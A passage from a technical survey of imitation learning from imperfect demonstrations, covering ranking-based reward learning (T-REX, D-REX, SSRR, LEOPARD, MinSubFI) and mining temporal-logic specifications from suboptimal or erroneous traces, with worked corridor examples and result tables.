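The ranking does not have to be perfect. On Hopper, T-REX tolerated errors in about 15% of the pairs. When paid online workers judged the Atari videos, they agreed with the true order in 63% to 88% of pairs, depending on the game, and the agent still beat the demonstrator in five of the eight games. For the simulated robots, ranking later stages of training above earlier ones worked about as well as the true ranking in most cases. Ranking by time could be useful wherever a learner's practice sessions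 were recorded, provided the learner was improving.

T-REX depends on the differences between good and bad demonstrations also separating good play from bad at higher levels of skill. This failed in Pong, where the learned reward favoured long games without a clear winner, presumably because a weak player who loses narrowly also loses slowly, whereas a strong player wins quickly. In the adventure game Hero, T-REX scored 0, although the best demonstration scored 13,235. A high score doesn't always mean the learned reward is accurate. In Q*bert, T-REX scored 32,346, against 800 for the best demonstration, by repeatedly luring an enemy off the edge of the board, but its learned reward tracked the true score poorly.

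### D-REX and SSRR: rankings from added noise

Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019), in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, removed the judge. Their method, D-REX, works as follows.

1. Train a policy to imitate the demonstrations.
2. Run this policy at several noise levels. At a level of 25%, for example, it takes a random action a quarter of the time.
3. Rank the runs by noise level, with the least noisy at the top.
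4. Apply T-REX to this ranking.

This works only if the demonstrator is better than random and performance falls as noise increases. The table compares the two methods on Atari. Each method used its own demonstrations, and each score is the best of three training runs.

| Game | Best demonstration for T-REX | T-REX | Best demonstration for D-REX | D-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,336 | 2,216 | 7,220 |
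| Breakout | 32 | 221 | 59 | 95 |
| Enduro | 84 | 587 | 134 | 248 |
| Pong | −6 | −2 | 14 | −9.5 |
| Q*bert | 800 | 32,346 | 850 | 22,544 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747 | 720 | 801 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,033 | 930 | 1,123 |

D-REX also beat the best demonstration on two simulated robots. Since noisy players tend to die early, the learned reward might have only rewarded staying alive. To check this, Brown and colleagues trained agents on a reward of 1 per time step. These agents did worse than D-REX in every game except Pong.

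The D-REX paper also gives a condition under which a learner is certain to beat the demonstrators' average:

average suboptimality gap > ε_Φ + 2e / (1 − γ).

Here e is the largest error of the learned reward in any state, and ε_Φ measures how far the learned policy's discounted feature totals are from those of an optimal policy. Poor demonstrators are therefore easier to beat. The three people who wait in the corridor have an average gap of 0.19, so even with ε_Φ = 0, the condition requires the learned reward to be wrong by no more than 0.0095 in any state, on a scale where completing the task is worth 1. The condition explains why improvement is possible but is too strict to predict improvement in practice.

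The paper also shows how fast comparisons narrow down the reward. Each comparison rules out the rewards on one side of a plane. If the planes were random, seven comparisons would be enough to remove 99% of the candidates, but real comparisons overlap much more. In the corridor example, all three comparisons impose the same constraint, w > 0.

Adding noise does not always make behaviour worse. Suppose someone fetches the key and then stands in the doorway forever. Their return is 0, but a noisy copy of their behaviour sometimes reaches the goal by chance, so D-REX would rank failures above successes. D-REX excludes demonstrators who do worse than random, as this one does, but a milder version of the problem affects competent people with bad habits. If a driver always brakes too early, noise makes early braking rarer, and D-REX will treat it as good driving. Pan and colleagues add that performance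 may not fall steadily with noise in complex tasks, and that D-REX assumes demonstrators of similar quality.

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, object that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels and ignores their size. Take three runs with returns r₁ > r₂ > r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. Only two terms of the loss contain r₂, and their sum is smallest when r₁ − r₂ = r₂ − r₃. The middle run therefore lands exactly halfway, whether its noise level was 50% or 1%. (This treats the returns as free numbers. A simple reward, such as a fixed charge per wait, leaves less freedom and need not put the middle run halfway.)

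Their method, SSRR, first learns a rough reward and a policy with adversarial IRL, which trains a reward to tell demonstrations apart from the policy's own behaviour. It then runs the policy at many noise levels η, scores the runs with the rough reward, and fits an S-shaped curve to the scores:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Finally, it trains a new reward whose total over each run matches the curve's value at that run's noise level. A variant called Noisy-AIRL also adds noise while learning the rough reward, so that this reward stays sensible for clumsy behaviour.

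The next table gives the true return of the trained policies and the correlation between learned and true rewards. The middle correlation column is for D-REX's loss applied to the runs that Noisy-AIRL generated.

| Robot | Best demonstration | D-REX return | SSRR return | D-REX correlation | D-REX correlation, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 1,085 | 1,619 | 2,853 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.94 |
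| Hopper | 1,253 | 1,574 | 3,298 | −0.02 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
| Ant | 1,202 | 2,185 | 3,944 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.97 |

On Hopper, most of the improvement in correlation comes from better runs and little from the curve, but on Ant the curve seems essential. The returns somewhat overstate both methods' performance, because Chen and colleagues trained each policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true one, which requires knowing the true reward.

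SSRR requires performance to follow an S-shaped curve as noise increases, and the rough reward to be approximately right. The curve fitted the data from ten test environments with an average R² of 0.996, but those tests added noise to well-trained policies, not to imitations of poor demonstrators. An S-shaped curve cannot fit the performance of the person who stops in the doorway, which first rises with noise and then falls. The rough reward also determines the heights of the curve, so its errors carry over into the final reward.

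Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five mediocre demonstrations. Its returns were 32% faster than the demonstrator's, and the ball's downward acceleration, which the team used to measure spin, was 14% higher. These averages include only successful strokes, which made up 75% of the robot's attempts.

### Learning from labelled failures

The simplest way to rank demonstrations is to label each one a success or a failure. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson, 2016) extended maximum causal entropy IRL to use a set of successful demonstrations and a set of failed ones. Failed demonstrations are difficult to learn from because they may be wrong in only one respect. For instance, the shortcut correctly ends at the goal.

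Their reward is (w_S + w_F) · f(s, a), where f is a list of features, and the two sets of weights follow different rules:

- w_S ← w_S − α × (policy's feature totals − successes' feature totals)
- w_F = (policy's feature totals − failures' feature totals) / λ.

The first rule pulls the policy towards the successes, with step size α. The second pushes it away from the failures, but only on features where the policy and the failures differ. If the policy never sets off the alarm and the failures always do, w_F penalizes the alarm. If both spend about the same time at the goal, w_F hardly changes the reward for being there. Training starts with a large λ, which makes the failures almost irrelevant, and gradually lowers it.

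The policy must still match the successes' feature totals, so this method does not aim to outperform them. Failures help it mainly in situations that the successes do not cover. In a simulation where a robot had to reach a target while avoiding a moving obstacle, using failures improved on ordinary IRL when the failures were the opposite of the successes, when they also reached the target, and when only they contained information about the obstacle. In the first case, the advantage persisted with successes from 2,000 starting positions and failures from only five.

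Shiarlis and colleagues also used 47 recordings of an expert steering a telepresence robot around people, and 59 of deliberately rude driving made in a simulator. The true reward was unknown, so they applied ordinary IRL to each set and treated the learned rewards as the true ones when generating and scoring new data. All the failures in these experiments came from pursuing a bad goal well. The experiments did not test failures by people who were trying to succeed, which would resemble the successes more closely.

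*Learning from Failures* (2025) applies the idea to language models, whose rewards are usually learned from pairs of better and worse answers. It gives extra weight to pairs labeled as failures, or requires a larger margin for them, and proves that fewer rewards then fit the data. But the smaller set may exclude the true reward, as can happen when error bounds are too tight.

### A partial specification as the judge

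A formula can also rank demonstrations. In *Learning from Demonstrations using Signal Temporal Logic*, Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2021) ask the user for a few requirements in signal temporal logic (STL), which extends LTL to numerical signals and time limits. STL gives each demonstration a robustness score for a requirement. The score is positive if the demonstration satisfies the requirement and negative if it violates it, and its size shows by how much. For "always stay at least one cell away from obstacles", the score is the demonstration's smallest distance to an obstacle, in cells, minus 1.

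The user marks each requirement as hard or soft and states which requirements depend on which others. In the grid experiments, avoiding obstacles came first, reaching the goal depended on it, and reaching the goal quickly depended on both. A requirement's weight is the total number of requirements minus the number it depends on. This gives weights of 3, 2 and 1, which are then rescaled to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The method then builds the reward in three steps.

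1. Each demonstration gets a grade, the weighted sum of its robustness scores.
2. If it satisfies the hard requirements, its states receive a share of the grade that rises steadily towards the end of the path. If it breaks one, only the offending states receive a (negative) reward.
3. The learner adds up these rewards over all demonstrations, multiplying each by the demonstration's rank.

In the corridor, this would penalise the shortcut only for entering the doorway. If the state were just the agent's cell, the penalty would also apply to the key route, which uses the same doorway. Puranic and colleagues reduce this problem by checking the agent's whole path against the hard requirements during training. They add the robustness to the agent's reward and end the episode at a violation.

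On a 5-by-5 grid, three demonstrations, one of them bad, gave a more accurate reward than maximum causal entropy IRL learned from at least 60 optimal ones. The user had already specified where the goal was and what to avoid, while maximum causal entropy IRL had to infer both, so the comparison mainly shows how many demonstrations a short specification can replace.

Ordering many requirements by hand is tedious, so Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2022), in *Learning Performance Graphs From Demonstrations via Task-Based Evaluations*, infer the order from the demonstrations. Suppose one driver scores 0.9 for safety and 0.2 for speed, and another scores 0.5 and 0.6. The first favours safety by 0.7 and the second favours speed by 0.1. Dividing each margin by the number of drivers gives 0.35 for safety and 0.05 for speed, so safety ranks higher by 0.30. If the difference is below a small threshold,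 neither gets priority. In a simulated driving study, the learned orderings matched those of the participants.

The method assumes that at least one demonstration satisfies every requirement and that performance reflects what the demonstrators intended. The second assumption is less plausible. If demonstrators score low on speed because they lack the skill to drive fast, the method wrongly infers that they don't care about speed.

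### LEOPARD: preferences, rankings and failures together

Brown, Ek and Mullins (2025), in *Learning from Preferences and Mixed Demonstrations in General Settings*, combine these kinds of evidence in a method called LEOPARD. It writes all feedback as partial orderings, in which some pairs have an order and others do not. For each item A that ranks above some others, the model is

Pr(A comes first) = exp(βR(A)) / (exp(βR(A)) + Σ exp(βR(B))),

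where the sum runs over every B ranked below A. With a single B and β = 1, this is the Bradley–Terry formula. If the total loss from these terms is below log 2, each probability exceeds one half, so the learned reward agrees with every comparison.

LEOPARD ranks good demonstrations above the agent's own attempts and bad demonstrations below them. It alternates between training the reward and training the agent, adding the agent's new attempts to the ranking. On four simulated tasks, with 16 runs each, it beat both a method that combines adversarial imitation with preferences and the common practice of learning from demonstrations and then preferences. The best mixture of feedback varied by task. Good demonstrations alone worked best on Lunar Lander and Ant, adding preferences worked best on HalfCheetah, and a grid with a cliff benefited from every type of feedback, including bad demonstrations.

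LEOPARD ranks the agent's attempts below the "good" demonstrations throughout training, which limits how far it can go beyond its demonstrators. Once the agent outperforms a good demonstration, that ranking is wrong, and further training pushes the reward in the wrong direction. The experiments would rarely expose this problem, because the good demonstrations came from agents trained on the true reward. The opposite error, ranking attempts too high, did arise on the cliff grid, where the agent's early attempts could be as bad as the bad demonstrations. Brown and colleagues changed the ordering there to allow for this.

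### Doing better on every cost at once

*Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (Shah, Agadakos and colleagues, 2025) presents MinSubFI, which looks for a policy that does at least as well as each demonstration on every cost feature, instead of fitting a single reward. "Satisficing" is the economist Herbert Simon's term for settling for something good enough, and the method assumes that each demonstration was acceptable to the person who gave it. A policy with lower costs on all features is better under any non-negative weighting of them, so the learner need not know the weights.

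The quantity to minimise is the subdominance, which for N demonstrations is

(1/N) × Σ over demonstrations Σₖ max(0, αₖ × (fₖ(agent) − fₖ(demonstration)) + 1),

where fₖ is the total of cost feature k and 1/αₖ is the margin by which the agent should beat the demonstration. In the corridor, let the features be the number of steps and whether the alarm rings, with both αₖ equal to 1. Against the three waiting demonstrators, the key route without waiting has a subdominance of 1, the best demonstration 1.33 and the shortcut 2. The method therefore picks the right route without any ranking. This depends on a person having listed the alarm as a cost. With steps as the only feature, the shortcut and the key route would both score 0.

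Shah and colleagues compared MinSubFI with T-REX on 100 demonstrations per task, most of them poor. One version of T-REX received the same cost features as MinSubFI. The table gives average true returns.

| Task | Demonstrations | T-REX | T-REX with cost features | MinSubFI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lunar Lander | 113 | −171 | 195 | 268 |
| Hopper | 858 | 1,335 | 2,657 | 1,470 |
| HalfCheetah | 686 | 1,017 | 1,535 | 1,591 |
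| Walker | 891 | 20 | 90 | 1,688 |
| Lunar Lander, human players | 173 | −569 | −310 | 193 |

MinSubFI beats the average demonstration on every task, while T-REX is much better on Hopper and much worse on Walker. In the last row, which is the most relevant to real data, only MinSubFI beat the players' average, though the best human attempt, at 303, was far better still.

Beating the demonstrators on the listed costs does not guarantee a good result. One version of MinSubFI learned its own cost features from preferences. On Lunar Lander, it beat the demonstrations on all the hand-written costs more often than any other method, yet its average return was −269. MinSubFI also produces a policy but no reward function that could be reused if the task changes.

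This line of work still lacks direct evidence that ranking demonstrators of uneven quality helps with language models. Kim and colleagues' arithmetic-tool experiment relied on error bounds instead of rankings. Brown and colleagues suggest using LEOPARD for language models but did not test it on one.

### Demonstrators who are equally good at different parts

Suppose Cleo waits twice on the start cell and then takes the key route without a pause, while Dan starts at once but waits twice in the doorway. Both have a return of 0.590, so an honest judge declares a tie. The tie shows at most that waiting changes the return by the same amount in both places. It is consistent with a reward function in which waiting has no effect, and with one in which waiting increases the return.

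One clearly worse attempt changes this. Suppose Eve waits twice in each place. She ranks below Cleo, which shows that waiting in the doorway is bad, and below Dan, which shows that waiting at the start is bad. The fitted reward then favours not waiting at all, which is better than anything the three of them did. Rankings can therefore combine the strengths of equally skilled people, but only if the data also contain attempts that lack those strengths.

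Judging each part separately would work without Eve, since Dan's start is better than Cleo's and Cleo's finish is better than Dan's. T-REX compares segments, but it gives each one the rank of the whole demonstration. If Dan waited three times instead of twice, Cleo would rank first overall, and T-REX would label her slow start as better than his quick one. Puranic and colleagues do score the parts of a task separately, if the user writes a requirement for each.

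MinSubFI has a version that compares segments directly. It starts the agent from states along a demonstration and concentrates on the segments the agent finds hardest to beat, so an excellent segment still serves as a standard even if the rest of the demonstration is poor. This suits Cleo and Dan well, but the results so far show no clear benefit. With segments of fixed length, the return rose from 1,688 to 1,861 on Walker but fell from 1,470 to 1,070 on Hopper, and from 193 to 6 with the human Lunar Lander players.

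## Mining specifications from demonstrations that succeed at needless cost

A demonstrator who completes the task slowly gives a specification miner a positive example but no negative ones. A formula that accepts every trace fits any set of successes, and a preference for simple formulas favours it because it is the shortest possible. Asking for failures would help, but Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Explaining Multi-stage Tasks by Learning Temporal Logic Formulas from Suboptimal Demonstrations*, point out that it can be unsafe to ask someone to spill a drink or crash a robot.

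The learner therefore needs a criterion other than simplicity that favours stricter formulas. Puranic and colleagues' ranking method avoids the problem because the user writes the requirements. According to the survey *What is Formal Verification without Specifications?* (2025), Roy and colleagues consider only formulas that accept every demonstration and stay within a size limit, and look for one with no stricter alternative among them. This excludes the empty formula but can turn coincidences into rules. If every demonstrator in the corridor happens to set off immediately, a rule against waiting fits the data and is stricter than the real task.

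### Using detours as evidence

In the corridor, the key route takes four steps and the shortcut takes two. Someone who only wanted to reach the goal would have taken the shortcut, so the detour suggests that the task requires something along the way.

Chou and colleagues build a method on this idea. They assume that the demonstrator minimises a cost, such as path length, among all trajectories that satisfy an unknown LTL formula. The demonstrator may fall short of the lowest possible cost c*, but only by a known factor:

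cost of demonstration ≤ (1 + δ) × c*.

Any trajectory with a cost below the demonstration's cost divided by 1 + δ therefore also has a cost below c*, so it must violate the true formula. These trajectories give the learner negative examples without anyone having to demonstrate a failure.

1. Propose a formula of the smallest size that accepts every demonstration and rejects every negative example found so far.
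2. Ask a planner for a trajectory that satisfies this formula and costs less than the threshold.
3. If the planner finds one, add it to the negative examples and return to the first step.
4. If no formula of the current size fits, allow a larger one.
5. Stop when the planner finds no cheaper trajectory for any demonstration.

Suppose the only demonstrator in the corridor waits twice and then takes the key route, and the cost is the number of steps. The demonstration takes 6 steps and the best possible takes 4, so the correct δ is 0.5. The table shows which formulas remain for different values of δ.

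| Declared δ | Threshold | "Reach the goal" (cheapest run: 2 steps) | The true formula (cheapest run: 4 steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | Rejected | Rejected |
| 0.5 (correct) | 4 | Rejected | Kept |
| 1 | 3 | Rejected | Kept |
| 2 | 2 | Kept | Kept |

If δ is too small, only formulas that require the waits remain. If it is somewhat too large, the result does not change, because no candidate's shortest run has three steps. A rough estimate of δ is therefore enough to infer a formula's structure, as long as it is not too low.

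*Learning temporal logic formulas from suboptimal demonstrations* (Chou, Ozay and Berenson, 2021) estimates δ by having the demonstrator repeat the task. It fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for the smallest of many random values, to the observed costs and uses the distribution's lower end as an estimate of the optimal cost c*. In a simulation with 25 repetitions, the lowest observed cost was 3.274 and the true optimum was 3.25. The method estimated the optimum as 3.248, which gave a δ of 0.008, slightly above the correct 0.007. This works when the errors vary and some attempts come close to the optimum. If a demonstrator waits twice every time, the cost is always 6, so the estimated δ would be 0 and the method would treat the waits as part of the task.

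### Locating the regions

A real robot records positions rather than propositions such as *key* or *door*, so the learner may have to work out where each proposition holds, for example by finding the edges of the region that counts as "at the doorway". Chou and colleagues do this with the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, which a trajectory must normally satisfy if no small change can lower its cost without breaking a constraint.

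Take a robot that moves from (0, 0) to (4, 0) with one stop on the way, where the cost is the sum of the squared lengths of the two moves. The cheapest stop is (2, 0), but the demonstrator stops at (2, 1). The learner knows that the stop must lie on or above some line y = θ, but does not know θ. At the demonstrated stop, the gradient of the cost is (0, 4), so moving down would make the path cheaper. With a multiplier λ for the strength of the constraint, the KKT conditions are

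- θ − 1 ≤ 0, so the stop is allowed
- λ ≥ 0
- λ × (θ − 1) = 0, so the constraint has force only at its boundary
- (0, 4) + λ × (0, −1) = (0, 0), so the constraint exactly balances the wish to move down.

The last condition gives λ = 4, and the third then gives θ = 1, so the demonstrator stopped on the edge of the region.

Suppose a less careful demonstrator stops at (2.1, 1.2). The gradient is now (0.4, 4.8), and no value of λ can balance the 0.4. For such cases, Chou and colleagues turn the last two conditions into penalties and minimise the total violation. The best fit is λ = 4.8 and θ = 1.2, with a violation of 0.4. This fit allows for the sideways error but places the edge of the region at the overshoot, so θ is wrong by 0.2. Chou and colleagues acknowledge that very suboptimal motion can lead to inaccurate regions.

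With several propositions, the learner must also determine whether each recorded point is inside each region. It uses a mixed-integer linear program to solve for these yes-or-no choices together with the edges, the multipliers and the formula.

### Spec-optimality

Running a planner for every candidate formula is slow, so Chou and colleagues first remove many bad candidates with a faster test, which they call spec-optimality. The test checks whether the demonstrator went to the edge of a region for no reason.

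The test looks at pairs of a proposition and a time step. For a whole number μ, a demonstration is μ-spec-optimal under a formula if at least one of these statements is true for every set of μ pairs:

- Removing the constraints that belong to these pairs leaves the demonstration locally optimal, so there is nothing to gain.
- Flipping the truth values of all these pairs makes the formula false, so the demonstrator had a reason.
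- The demonstration is incompatible with the flipped values. A point on the boundary of a region can count as inside or outside, but any other point cannot.

The example has two regions and a five-point path of minimal length. The path touches region 1 at the second point and region 2 at the fourth. With μ = 1, there are ten point-region pairs to check. In eight of them, the point is not on the region's boundary, so the third statement is true. The other two are the pairs where the path touches the region.

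The demonstration passes under the formula "visit both regions" because flipping either of these two values makes the formula false. Under "visit either region", the formula stays true after a flip, and skipping that region would shorten the path. None of the three statements is true, so the test rejects this formula. It also rejects the formula that accepts everything.

The test cannot determine the order of the visits. The true task is to visit region 1 and then region 2, which is also the shortest order for the first path's start and end. The second path has a different start and end, and the demonstrator has to take a detour to keep this order. Flipping a visit makes both "visit both" and "visit 1, then 2" false, so the second path passes the test under both formulas. Only the planner can distinguish the two formulas, by finding a shorter path that visits region 2 first.

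| Candidate formula | Accepts the first path | First path is 1-spec-optimal | No cheaper run than the first path | No cheaper run than the second path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visit either region | Yes | No | No | No |
| Visit both regions | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Visit 1, then 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Chou and colleagues prove that a demonstration with the lowest possible cost is μ-spec-optimal under the true formula for every μ. A larger μ can remove more candidates but makes the program harder to solve. The proof does not cover suboptimal demonstrations, and the test has no allowance like δ. The test can therefore reject the true formula if a demonstrator needlessly drives to the edge of an irrelevant region.

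### Guarantees and experiments

The main theorem guarantees that the search returns the shortest formula under which every demonstration is optimal (up to δ), if such a formula exists. It assumes that the planner always finds a lower-cost trajectory when there is one, that each demonstration satisfies the KKT conditions given its high-level plan, and that the true formula is among the candidates. Because of the second assumption, the guarantee covers demonstrations that take a poor route better than demonstrations that move clumsily.

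The shortest formula may also be too permissive. In the corridor, F (*key* ∧ *goal*), which means "at some point, be at the goal with the key", is shorter than the true formula. The lowest-cost run that satisfies it also takes four steps, so no test rules it out. But it allows the agent to enter the doorway, set off the alarm, go back for the key and then finish. A cost-based learner can discover a prohibition only if obeying it raises the minimum cost of the task.

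An experiment with a point robot shows the same effect. The robot had to visit a mug, a coffee machine and a goal in that order, while avoiding two obstacles. After one demonstration, the learned formula did not require the robot to visit the coffee machine before the goal, because on that floor plan the correct order was also the most efficient. Adding a demonstration on another floor plan, where the correct order meant doubling back, produced the full formula.

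Two human demonstrations in virtual reality showed a simulated seven-joint arm how to press a tap's button, grasp a cup and carry it upright to a customer. Chou and colleagues set δ to 0.7, which allows costs up to 70% above the optimum. The first two candidate formulas allowed the arm to visit the button and the cup in either order, and the planner found lower-cost trajectories for both. The third candidate was the true formula. It did not include an irrelevant hand-off area that both demonstrations passed through, because passing through had added no cost.

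In a quadrotor simulation, the method learned the regions, the formula and the cost weights together from four demonstrations. With only one demonstration, it misidentified one of the places to visit as the building to avoid. This experiment provides little evidence about wasteful demonstrators, because the demonstrations minimised the cost.

The most ambitious test used one virtual-reality demonstration of packing and delivering groceries, with 15 propositions, nine of them about irrelevant objects. The search found the true formula after rejecting 13 candidates in about five minutes. A real robot arm then carried out the task with different furniture and object positions. To save time, Chou and colleagues limited the search to a fixed supply of operators, so it was no longer guaranteed to find the shortest formula. The supply contained the operators in the true formula plus one spare "eventually".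 Someone who did not already know the formula would have had to search more widely.

### Comparing demonstrators with random behaviour

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues, whose lava example appeared earlier, also favour strict formulas, but they do so without using a cost and allow some demonstrations to fail. They prefer a formula that the demonstrations satisfy much more often than random behaviour does.

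Let p be the probability that the demonstrator satisfies a formula and q the probability that uniformly random actions satisfy it. Among all distributions over traces with success rate p, the method uses the maximum-entropy one, which has the form

Pr(trace) ∝ Pr(trace under random actions) × exp(λ × [1 if the trace satisfies the formula, 0 if not]).

Since the last factor takes only two values, the formula simplifies. A successful trace is p/q times as likely as under random actions, and a failed one is (1 − p)/(1 − q) times as likely. If p is estimated by the share of the N demonstrations that succeed, the log-likelihood, apart from a constant, is

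score = N × [p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

The bracketed term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two success rates. On its own, it would give a formula and its negation the same score, much like a reward and its reversal in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues avoid this by assuming that the demonstrator does at least as well as chance and setting the score to zero when p is below q.

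With ten demonstrations, a formula satisfied by nine of them and by 10% of random runs scores about 17.6. A formula satisfied by five of them and by 1% of random runs scores about 16.1, and a formula that accepts everything scores 0. If all three are equally likely beforehand, the first is about four times as probable as the second. The method therefore selects the first formula and treats the one demonstration that violates it as a failure.

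The corridor example shows how much error the method can tolerate. The next table assumes runs of ten steps, in which moving left on the key cell has no effect. The last rule requires the full task and forbids waiting before fetching the key. Apart from the waits and shortcuts listed in the column headings, the demonstrators take the key route at once.

| Rule | Random success | All ten go straight for the key | One waits first | One waits, three take the shortcut | One waits, four take the shortcut |
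|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything is allowed | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Reach the goal | 50.6% | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Full task | 15.8% | 18.4 | 18.4 | 7.3 | 5.0 |
| Full task without waiting first | 11.3% | 21.8 | 16.5 | 6.8 | 4.6 |

Perfect demonstrations lead to a rule that is too strict, and including a single needless wait corrects it. Some waste is useful because it shows what the task permits. When three in ten demonstrations take a shortcut, the full task still scores highest, but when four do, the highest-scoring task no longer requires the key.

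If two formulas accept the same demonstrations and one implies the other, the stricter one scores at least as high. The method uses this property to search efficiently. It starts from the formula that rejects everything and moves towards more permissive ones, estimating q only when a formula accepts more demonstrations than each of its immediate predecessors.

Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues tested this on a robot that already knew it had to recharge and avoid lava. It had to learn, from five demonstrations, not to recharge while wet. The search found the correct formula among 930 candidates in about 95 seconds, after estimating q for 172 of them. They did not vary the number of failed demonstrations, so they did not test the tolerance for errors that the formula suggests.

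### Demonstration Informed Specification Search

A list of 930 formulas is short enough to search in order, but there are infinitely many automata. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Demonstration Informed Specification Search*, introduced DISS, which uses the most surprising parts of a demonstration to decide which automaton to try next. The surprise of a demonstration is −ln of its probability under a maximum-entropy agent that pursues the candidate task. DISS looks for an automaton with a low value of

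energy = size of the automaton + θ × total surprise.

One round works as follows.

1. Draw a small automaton that is consistent with the current labelled examples. At the start there are none.
2. Calculate how an agent pursuing this task would behave, and how surprising the demonstrations are.
3. For each point in a demonstration, calculate how the surprise would change if leaving the demonstrated path there became more valuable.
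4. Choose a point, favouring those where the change is large. If making departures more valuable would increase the surprise, pick a path that leaves there and that the automaton accepts, and label it a failure. If it would reduce the surprise, pick a rejected path and label it a success.
5. Add this example and draw a new automaton. Keep the change if it lowers the energy, and sometimes even if it does not, to avoid getting stuck. Every ten rounds, return to one of the better earlier sets of examples.

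If the first automaton for the corridor accepts any run that reaches the goal, the demonstrator's first move to the left is surprising. DISS may then label the shortcut a failure, and the next automaton has to reject it. Chou and colleagues' planner would produce the same negative example, but DISS treats the label as a guess it can later withdraw.

The experiments used an eight-by-eight grid where wind sometimes pushed the agent off course. The true task was again to recharge without touching lava and to dry off before recharging. In one test, DISS received two complete demonstrations and no other information. In the other, it received one incomplete demonstration and information about recharging and lava. It found a probable automaton in fewer than six rounds in the second test, and in both tests it reached lower energies than a search that tried automata in order of size.

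| Method | Time for the first test | Time for the second test |
|---|---|---|
| DISS | 542 s | 353 s |
| DISS, choosing points at random | 764 s | 464 s |
| Trying automata in order of size | 617 s | 820 s |

The automata that DISS found contained the rule about drying off, but they differed from the true automaton in ways that could hardly be detected from behaviour on this grid. Without other information, no method can learn a rule about avoiding lava from behaviour on a grid that has no lava.

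DISS can also go wrong when another action would have had the same effect as the last action of a successful demonstration. It may infer that the alternative leads to failure, which in effect labels the demonstration itself a failure. To fix this, the paper treats actions as equivalent until some candidate task gives them different values.

DISS allows demonstrations to fail, but how much failure it tolerates depends on the rationality parameter, which the experiments fixed at 10 because there were so few demonstrations. In the corridor, this makes each successful run e¹⁰ times as likely as each failed one. Each success raises the log-likelihood of the full task relative to "reach the goal" by 1.16, and each shortcut lowers it by 8.84. It takes eight successes to outweigh one shortcut, before counting the full task's larger automaton. With more data, one can instead estimate the demonstrator's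 success rate for each candidate specification, which makes the method more tolerant of failures.

### Bayesian specification inference

*Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) restricts formulas to combinations of three templates: something must always be true, a subtask must eventually be complete, and one subtask must come before another. The method returns a probability distribution over these formulas.

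The likelihood favours strict formulas by counting clauses. If a demonstration satisfies a formula with n clauses, its likelihood is proportional to 2ⁿ; otherwise, it is proportional to a small constant. The corridor formula has three clauses and "reach the goal" has one, so each demonstration that satisfies both multiplies the odds of the corridor formula over the simpler one by four. In a simulated navigation task, a likelihood that ignored the number of clauses tended to favour simple, uninformative formulas.

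The method was less reliable at distinguishing rules from habits. Six people gave 71 demonstrations of setting a dinner table, where the only required order was large plate, small plate, bowl. With one choice of prior, the most probable formula also required the fork before the spoon, an order that people had broken in only four demonstrations. Shah and colleagues had set the penalty so that one violation would cancel the evidence of four successes, so the four violations cancelled only 16 of the 67 demonstrations that followed the habit. A robot that obeys this extra rule still sets the table correctly, but it may wait unnecessarily if the fork is missing.

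### When the assumption about the demonstrator is wrong

The methods make different assumptions, so the same imperfection affects them differently. The table shows two cases in the corridor. In the first, all ten people wait twice before taking the key route. In the second, nine people take the key route without waiting and one takes the shortcut.

| Method | Assumption about the demonstrator | Everyone waits twice | One in ten takes the shortcut |
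|---|---|---|---|
| Chou and colleagues | Always succeeds, at a cost within a factor of 1 + δ of the best | The waits become part of the task if δ is below 0.5 | No formula fits if δ is below 1 |
| Maximum-entropy likelihood | Succeeds at least as often as random behaviour | The waits become part of the task if a candidate formula can express them | The full task still scores higher than "reach the goal" |
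| DISS | Prefers success, with a given or estimated reliability | The waits disappear if the learner merges repeated observations | The full task is still less surprising, but only just if the rationality parameter is 10 |
| Bayesian inference | Usually satisfies the formula | The templates cannot express the waits | The shortcut cancels four of the nine successes |

The shortcut most damages Chou and colleagues' method because the formula must accept every demonstration. The formula would have to accept the two-step shortcut, but the nine four-step demonstrations imply that any run that short is a failure. The search would keep trying larger formulas without finding one that fits. Chou and colleagues list mislabelled demonstrations as future work. Errors in the trace itself need separate treatment, which Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes propose in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from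 Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026).

When demonstrators share a habit of waiting, DISS and Bayesian inference avoid learning it as a requirement only because they cannot represent the waits. The DISS experiments merged repeated colours into one to discourage automata that count. In the corridor, this would make a slow start look the same as a quick one. But if the task required waiting, for example until a light turned green, merging could hide that requirement. By contrast, the templates in the dinner-table experiment could express order, so the learned specification included a habitual order as a rule.

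## Mining specifications from traces that contain errors

The methods described so far treat each trace as an accurate record of what the demonstrator did, but a failed run can be mislabeled as a success, and a sensor can miss an event. Suppose the corridor runs labeled successful include the trace {}, {}, {}, {door}, {goal}, which shows the agent entering the doorway without the key. At least three histories could have produced this trace.

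| Error | What happened | Correct repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong label | A technician testing the alarm waited twice and took the shortcut, and someone filed this failed run as a success | Change the label to "failure" |
| Wrong content | The demonstrator took the key route perfectly, but the key sensor was dead | Add *key* to the last four steps |
| Real violation | The demonstrator waited twice, then took the shortcut in the mistaken belief that the key was in a pocket, and nobody checked the result | Keep the trace, but count it as a failure |

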